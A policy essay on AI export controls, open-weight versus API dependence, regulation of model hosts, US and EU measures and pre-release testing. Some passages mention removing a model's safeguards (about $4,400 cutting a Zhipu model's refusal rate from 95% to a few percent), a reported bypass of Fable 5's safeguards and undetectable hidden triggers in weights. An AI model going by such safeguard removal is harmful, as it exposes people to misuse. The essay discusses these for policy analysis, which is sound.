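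The ministry published a draft on 16 October that would add 23 AI technologies to China's lists of prohibited and restricted exports. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the outright bans would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, central government work or critical infrastructure. Few models that companies publish for general use are likely to fit those descriptions.

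The restricted list could matter more. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports how the draft would treat the different ways of reaching a model:

| Way of supplying the model abroad | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| API, website or app | Outside the controls |
| Weights and papers already public | Outside the controls |
| New open-source exports of restricted technology | Simplified licensing |
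| Deployment abroad of a model containing restricted technology | Within the controls |

A new model isn't public until its developer releases it, so the exemption for public technology may not cover the first release of its weights. The ministry could then delay or refuse that release, though the promise of simplified licensing suggests that it expects to approve most releases.

The exemption for APIs makes sense if the aim is to protect technology, because a customer who sends prompts to a server in Hangzhou never receives the weights. But it favours the arrangement that leaves foreign customers more dependent on China. China can order DeepSeek to close a foreign ministry's API account, but it can't recall weights stored on the ministry's own server. If developers responded to the rules by publishing fewer weights and selling more API access, their foreign users would be less protected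 from being cut off than they are now.

There was little sign of this in the weeks after the draft appeared, when Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights. But one release by one company doesn't show how the ministry will treat a more dangerous model, and the final rules may differ from the draft, which was open for public comment until 15 November. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the ministry described the revision as routine and not aimed at any country.

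Withholding models would also hurt China. Companies have reportedly warned regulators that tighter controls would limit their adoption abroad, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*. If Beijing blocked one important release, every foreign user would have a reason to prepare to switch away from Chinese models before it blocked another. Beijing might still withhold a model that could find and exploit software flaws without help, since the ministry cited misuse of such systems as one reason for the controls.

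### What the United States cut off in June 2026

The clearest recent example of a government withholding AI from foreigners is the US Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026, which led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released both three days earlier, Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for a small group of trusted partners doing defensive security work. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

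The ban on foreign nationals applied even to those living in the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Americans lost access too, because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality. Everyone could still use Anthropic's older models.

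Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government let a group of American organisations resume using Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 became available worldwide through Anthropic's own services the next day, 19 days after the cut-off. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait for those services to be reconnected.

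This episode met the first condition for dependence, since the government could withhold the models immediately and without warning. It was a weak test of the second condition because customers had had access to Fable 5 for only three days. Few could have built anything important on it, and most could return to the Claude model they had used the week before. A similar order covering every Claude model would do much more damage to a ministry that had spent two years building its systems around them.

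Europeans disagreed about how much the episode should worry them. In *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, Reiners (2026) calls the fear that Washington would cut off its allies "overblown". Reiners argues that officials reacted hastily to a reported way around Fable 5's safeguards, using export controls because they had no other tool, and that if they wanted to pressure Europe, they could do so without shutting down the services of highly profitable American companies.

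That is a good argument about the likelihood of a deliberate cut-off, but customers lose the same service whether or not the government meant to coerce anyone. A hasty decision may even be the greater risk, because nobody can foresee it from a diplomatic dispute. Reiners also reports that Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital official, asked Washington for guaranteed access to American chips and models and returned without it.

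Switching to another American supplier might not have solved the problem. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. A customer that wants protection from US government decisions needs a model from another country or a copy it can run itself. Reiners therefore expects Chinese open models to appeal to Europeans, even though the EU has become more worried about Chinese technology.

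### A ministry with old weights and a ministry with a foreign API

Two ministries outside China and the United States might both use AI to process benefit applications. One runs a downloaded copy of K3 on its own server, while the other buys access to a model through a foreign company's API. Their risks depend on which company provides the service and which government takes action.

| Event | Own copy of K3 | Moonshot's API | K3 from an American host | Closed American model's API |
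|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot stops publishing new weights | Keeps working, but falls behind | Keeps working, perhaps with newer models | Keeps working, but falls behind unless Moonshot supplies the host privately | No effect |
| China orders Moonshot to stop serving foreigners | Keeps working | Stops | Keeps working | No effect |
| The US orders American companies to stop serving the model to foreigners | Keeps working | Keeps working | Stops, but the ministry can move K3 to another host | Stops, and the ministry has to change models |
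| The ministry's chips fail and the US blocks replacements | Stops unless the ministry finds other chips | Keeps working | Keeps working | Keeps working |

The ministry with its own copy of the model has exchanged one kind of foreign dependence for another. Its server probably uses Nvidia chips, and American policy on exporting them has been unpredictable. Sharma notes that the US government issued a rule one January limiting developing countries' access to computing power, then withdrew it by May. But a ban on new chips would normally leave the ministry much more time to respond than the closure of an API account, because the chips it already has would keep working.

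A rough calculation shows how much that time is worth. Suppose the AI saves each ministry $100,000 a month. If a foreign government closes the API, the second ministry loses the whole amount until it finds a replacement. If China stops the release of new weights, the first ministry loses only the improvements it would have received. Assume these would have added another $5,000 to the monthly savings with each month that passed. After *t* months,

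**loss from a closed API = $100,000 × t**

**loss from keeping an old model = $5,000 × t² ÷ 2**

After six months, the closed API has cost $600,000 and the old model $90,000. The old model's cost doesn't reach $600,000 until 40 months have passed, which is ample time to choose and test another model. Withholding the next release would therefore do harm slowly. The threat would become serious only if no other country offered a suitable replacement for years, or if the ministry needed the newest model for work such as defending its network against attackers who already had it.

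The calculation makes the API look worse than it is for a ministry that can change suppliers quickly. If the move takes two weeks, the closure costs about $50,000. Running a server for K3 at Runpod's price costs nearly $52,000 a month, so keeping one running solely as insurance would cost the ministry more in a month than the interruption would.

Storing the weights costs much less than running them. A ministry could keep a copy of K3, use an API for its daily work and rent a domestic server if the API closed. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* likewise advises companies that rely on Chinese open models to have another provider ready, since future releases may not come with downloadable weights. The ministry would need to test its backup before an emergency. Otherwise, it might discover a fault, such as the silent loss of reasoning on Kummer's server,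 only after losing the API, and have to repair the backup while applications for benefits piled up.

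## Regulating open models through their hosts

A government can't recall weights that people have downloaded, and it seldom knows who has them. Hosts are much easier to find. Artificial Analysis compares 11 companies that sell access to Kimi K3, and each has customers, a bank account and a business to lose. If a host operates in the United States, a regulator there can demand its records and a court can fine it.

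### What hosts can do that developers can't

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews proposals to give the companies that supply AI computing four jobs: securing systems, keeping records, verifying facts for regulators and enforcing rules. A company hosting K3 might protect its service from intruders, log requests, check who its customers are and close the accounts of those who attack other people's computers. Ansari also rated 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling AI use at inference, and found that major providers already used the basic technology for 15 of them commercially.

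Developers of open models are in a poor position to do this work. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face. Only 21.2% came with an acceptable-use policy, and 61.4% had permissive licences, which grant such broad rights that they leave little legal room for such a policy. Even a developer with an enforceable policy usually has no practical way to see what people do with the model after downloading it.

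Existing rules for advanced AI mostly don't cover this stage. Ansari compared the EU's AI Act, a revoked American executive order and Britain's emerging code of practice, and found that all three set thresholds for the computation used in training but none for inference.

### The five routes under a rule on hosts

Suppose the United States required every company selling access to K3 to identify its customers and look for signs of hacking. Amazon and Fireworks would have to comply. Moonshot's own API would be harder to regulate, because Moonshot is in Beijing. The US government could forbid American companies to send requests to it, but couldn't inspect its logs. A third-party host in another country would be just as hard to regulate if it had no American business.

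A rule that covered only sellers of model access would not apply to self-hosting on rented servers. Runpod, for example, rents out the machine, and the customer installs K3. If the rule also covered server rental, Runpod could check the customer's identity, but to see the prompts it would have to look inside a machine that the customer may have rented to keep them private. When people run the model on their own hardware, there is no host to regulate.

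Whether the rule covers derivatives depends on how it defines a host. Cursor sold a model built on Kimi under another name, so a rule that listed models by name could have missed it. The rule would also have to settle who is responsible when companies share the work of hosting a model, as Microsoft and Fireworks do for K3.

A rule on hosts therefore covers large models much better than small ones. This gap matters less for hacking than for some other harms, because the open models that have worried security agencies most, such as GLM-5.3, are too big to run on a laptop. The rule does little about altered image generators that run on home computers.

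### American measures by legal status

By early December 2026, the United States had banned some Chinese AI from government work but had not generally barred private companies from using or hosting Chinese open models. The table separates laws, abandoned drafts and ideas because news reports often mix them.

| Measure | Status | Whom it binds or would bind |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1532 of the defence policy law for 2026 | Enacted | The Pentagon and its contractors |
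| Section 6604 of the same law | Enacted | Intelligence agencies, which must remove DeepSeek |
| Homeland Security's order on DeepSeek | Issued in July 2026 | Federal civilian agencies |
| Identification of end users at overseas data centres | In force since 16 November 2026 | Data centres serving companies from China and several other countries |
| Liability for hosting Chinese models | Officials considered an executive order in 2025 and dropped it | US hosts |
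| Supply-chain rules on Chinese open models | Officials circulated drafts in 2025 and dropped them | Companies using or supplying the models, depending on the final text |
| More Chinese developers on the Entity List | Officials have considered it; none listed over distillation by mid-October 2026 | Companies exporting to those developers |
| Public disclosure of Chinese models | Officials were discussing it in November 2026 | US companies that use them |

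Section 1532 of the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act names DeepSeek and its parent, High Flyer. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) explains that contractors may not use the covered systems either, and that the defence secretary can grant waivers case by case. Summaries differ on how far the ban goes. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes it as covering systems from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The law firm Freshfields considers DeepSeek's corporate family the main target, but warns that contractors must also look into the origins and ownership of other AI. Qwen may therefore also be covered. Moving to an American host wouldn't help a contractor, because whether a system is covered depends on who developed the model.

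In 2025, officials considered an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. According to Axios, officials who feared regulation would stifle innovation blocked this and that year's other plans, but K3's success in July 2026 revived interest in restrictions.

Such an order could have worked much like a ban. No test can rule out a hidden trigger in a model's weights, so no host could honestly guarantee that a model has none. Suppose a host sells $10 million of K3 a year and has $3 million left after paying Moonshot and renting servers. A 1% yearly chance of a $300 million claim would cost it an average of $3 million a year, all it had left. A large cloud company would probably drop the model. A tiny host with few assets might keep selling it, leaving customers with the hosts least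 able to pay for a breach.

The Commerce Department's Entity List restricts exports to the organisations on it. Zhipu is already listed, yet Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* reports that the American coding platforms Cursor and Windsurf have integrated its models. This suggests that a listing doesn't cut off American access to a developer's models in practice, contrary to what Axios' source expected. The listing restricts what Americans send to Zhipu, and they can download its models without sending it anything. The threat of a listing may still scare companies away, especially those negotiating contracts with a developer. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that the government had listed no developer over distillation by mid-October.

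Commerce has a more suitable power in its programme for securing information technology supply chains, which could bar American companies from hosting Chinese models or passing requests to Chinese APIs, according to the same Just Security article. Commerce used this power against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky in 2024, and against a category of Chinese and Russian technology for internet-connected cars in 2025. A ban on one developer could use the Kaspersky approach, while a ban on certain models or uses could use the approach taken with cars.

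**Disclosure.** In November, officials at the Treasury and the White House science office were discussing whether to make companies such as Airbnb state on their websites that they use Chinese models. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story, cites three people who described the idea as a way to discourage use without new restrictions. It was unclear whether the plan had much support.

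Disclosure would have given Cursor's customers information they wanted. But a notice that named only the developer would not distinguish Airbnb, which runs Qwen through American providers, from a company that sends its customers' messages to Alibaba in China. A useful notice would also name the host and the country where the model runs.

The White House has excluded published weights from its voluntary testing programme. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework provides for government review of closed models before release and is not to be interpreted as restricting open models after release. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports that a bill that advanced in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

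### The House investigation

On 20 November 2026, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairmen of the House committees on China and homeland security, published a 50-page report on American companies' use of Chinese open models. They had written to Airbnb and Cursor's maker, Anysphere, in April, and to the delivery company DoorDash in July. All three supplied documents and briefed the committees' staff. The House Homeland Security Committee says investigators also reviewed internal evaluation records, received classified briefings and held closed meetings with agencies, companies and academics.

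According to the companies' answers, reported in IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States, and DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operations. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer or signed a contract with one, so records of spending on Chinese suppliers would not show this use.

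The chairmen's conclusions go further than the companies' evidence in several places.

| Evidence | What the chairmen infer | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Airbnb's Qwen assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day | American businesses already use Chinese models widely | How typical the three companies are; the chairmen call them "illustrative, not exhaustive" |
| DoorDash might need six months to replace one model, but could replace most others almost immediately | American companies risk becoming dependent | Whether many companies have systems like the one that is hard to change |
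| Three security agencies assessed that six Chinese developers had distilled American models on an industrial scale | Much of China's apparent progress rests on American models | How much of any model's ability came from distillation |
| China's State Council called for an open-source ecosystem with "international influence" | Open release is a deliberate strategy to create dependence | How far developers publish for this reason and how far to win customers |

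DoorDash's answer is better evidence against a general dependence on Chinese models than for one. Airbnb also told Reuters that its AI runs "overwhelmingly on U.S.-origin models", which could be true even with 80,000 Qwen exchanges a day. The title of the House Select Committee on China's press release announcing the report, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), suggests a much stronger dependence than either company described.

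The chairmen also cite a Chinese military tender that required DeepSeek and note that American companies use some of the same model families as China's army. This mainly shows that the models have many uses, and is weak evidence of a danger to an American company running its own copy.

Their evidence on safeguards is more worrying. According to the report's figures, as given in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), an estimated $4,400 was enough to lower the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest open model from about 95% to between 3% and 6%.

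The chairmen made 12 recommendations, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). They want the government to support American open models, test Chinese ones systematically and develop an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. They would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. These proposals to Congress and the administration have no legal force. They fit the case-by-case approach in the chairmen's July letter to DoorDash. In that letter, quoted in the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026), the chairmen accepted that companies had practical reasons to use Chinese models and asked for "appropriately tailored safeguards" in high-risk applications.

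### Developers, modifiers and hosts under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts most of its duties for general-purpose models on the provider, meaning the company that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the European market under its own name. Article 53 requires providers to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two requirements, but not the last two, if they publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use.

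The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers of these models must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. A common rule of thumb gives

**training computation ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens**

With 104 billion active parameters, K3 would pass the threshold at about 16 trillion training tokens. Its developer hasn't disclosed the size of its training data, but a model this large probably exceeds the threshold.

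K3 might not qualify for the exemption anyway. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission said a licence isn't free and open-source for this purpose if it requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses. K3's terms for large hosts may count as such a requirement, while the MIT licence for DeepSeek's R1 has no such requirement.

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original training computation. Cursor probably qualifies, because its own training for Composer 2 used about three times as much computing as the Kimi base, going by its executive's figures. A law firm that fine-tuned K3 once on 10,000 contracts of 100,000 tokens each would stay far below the limit, since it would use a billion tokens, less than 0.01% of 16 trillion.

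A company that only hosts another developer's model is generally not the provider, and these rules set no separate duties for hosts. Selling K3 by the token doesn't require Amazon to repeat Moonshot's risk tests. Amazon could take on duties by altering the model enough or by building it into a product, since the Act also regulates AI systems according to their use. The open-source exemption gives no general protection to a product used for a high-risk purpose, such as screening job applicants. If a developer clearly excludes the European market and another company then puts the model into a product for Europeans, the guidelines treat the second company as the model's provider.

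Europe's model rules therefore apply to the company that trained K3, or to one that retrained it heavily. The company hosting K3 may have no duty under those rules to identify its customers or look for misuse.

### Misuse that moves elsewhere

If American hosts check their customers, someone planning an attack can go to a foreign host or rent a server. A rough estimate of a rule's effect is

**share of misuse prevented = share on covered hosts × share the hosts detect × share of those detected who give up**

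If covered hosts served 60% of misuse, detected half of it, and 40% of the people they caught gave up, the rule would prevent 12% of all misuse. Nobody has measured these shares. The share who give up is probably high among bored teenagers and close to zero among intelligence agencies. Ansari likewise found no adequate method against a well-resourced state running its own models. Still, CrowdStrike judged the attacker in the South Korean bank breaches to be fairly unskilled, so stopping people who can't set up their own server would have some value.

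One response is to extend identity checks to companies that rent out servers. The November 2026 chip rule does something similar for a different purpose. Overseas data centres serving companies from countries including China, Russia, Iran and Cuba must now identify their end users, Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. Knowing a customer's name helps the police after an attack, but the data centre still won't know what the customer is doing.

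Hosts could also share warnings. If 24 hosts each catch 95% of attackers, an attacker who tries them all has a 71% chance of getting past at least one. That chance would fall to 5% if the first host to catch the attacker alerted the rest and they recognised the same person, because the attacker would then have to fool the first host tried. Real attackers would do better than 5% by using false names and many accounts.

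Sharing also makes mistakes more harmful. If one host mistook an investigation like Hugging Face's for an attack, a shared blacklist could shut the investigators out of all 24 hosts. Hosts would need a quick appeals process and a rule for sharing evidence without sharing customers' prompts. Ansari notes that privacy problems are more serious here than in monitoring training, because the records concern what individual people ask.

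### American companies that lose cheap models

A ban on hosting would hurt small firms most. Airbnb could probably afford to run Qwen itself, but a law firm with a few contracts a day couldn't keep a K3 server busy, so it would have to buy another model.

The replacements may also be worse or more expensive. Bot Mutiny reports that the best American open model ranked tenth on the list the committees used, behind six Chinese ones. American options include NVIDIA's Nemotron, Meta's Muse Glimmer and Reflection AI's Beam, and one of these may be good enough for sorting invoices. Restrictions could leave customers more exposed to OpenAI's and Anthropic's prices. Chan told Axios that the administration seemed more afraid of "a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition.

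Supporters of restrictions can reply that a ban needn't cover every use. Keeping a Chinese model out of a power station's control system would not affect most businesses. The boundary is less clear for code. As the Just Security article that favours restrictions points out, a program that a start-up writes with Kimi may later end up with a defence contractor. But that is a reason to check the code whichever model wrote it.

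### Publishing weights as protected speech

American courts have treated some computer code as speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. Neither case settles how courts should treat weights. The comparison with source code is imperfect because people don't read the 2.8 trillion weights of Moonshot's K3 to learn the company's opinions, although researchers publish and study weights to share their results.

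As a foreign company acting abroad, Moonshot probably couldn't claim First Amendment rights, but Americans who want its weights might. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office to deliver communist propaganda from abroad.

The free-speech objection is much stronger against a ban on publishing or downloading weights than against a rule on hosts, because requiring Amazon to check its customers leaves everyone free to post the files. But if the government barred hosts from selling K3 because of the model's answers about Taiwan, it would be regulating content, and courts review such rules most strictly. Security flaws would be a safer reason. The Supreme Court's 2025 decision upholding the law against TikTok gives the government limited support, because the Court relied on the app's collection of Americans' data, and a copy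 of K3 on an American server need not send any data to China.

### Testing before hosts may sell a model

Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes requiring all models, American and Chinese, to pass tests for dangers involving cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control before entering the American market. For Chinese open models, the requirement would be enforced through hosts. Moonshot could still post its weights anywhere, but Amazon couldn't sell access to the model until it had passed. Because the rule wouldn't single out a country, it would be easier to defend to allies and perhaps in court.

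Voluntary testing has left large gaps. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, reviewed 37 families of open models released from 2025 to April 2026. Only one met all four of their proposed standards, and most met none. Hosts haven't filled these gaps. According to *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, Microsoft once said it had tested DeepSeek's R1, but its documentation now says that models it doesn't sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft". The same article estimates that regular government testing would cost $60 million a year, which is small compared with what cloud providers could earn from these models.

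Delay is a constraint, as well as money. In the article, a former State Department official recalls that CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. A host barred from selling an untested model would lose those months of sales, and its customers might go abroad. A deadline would help. If the testers hadn't reported within, say, 30 days, hosts could start selling the model under extra monitoring.

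Officials would also have to decide which versions and settings of a model a passing test result covers. For K3, they would have to test both the released version and a copy with its refusals removed. A host may also use different settings or a fine-tuned copy. Regulators could check for this by comparing each service with a reference copy of the approved weights, though such audits can miss a host that substitutes another model for only some requests.
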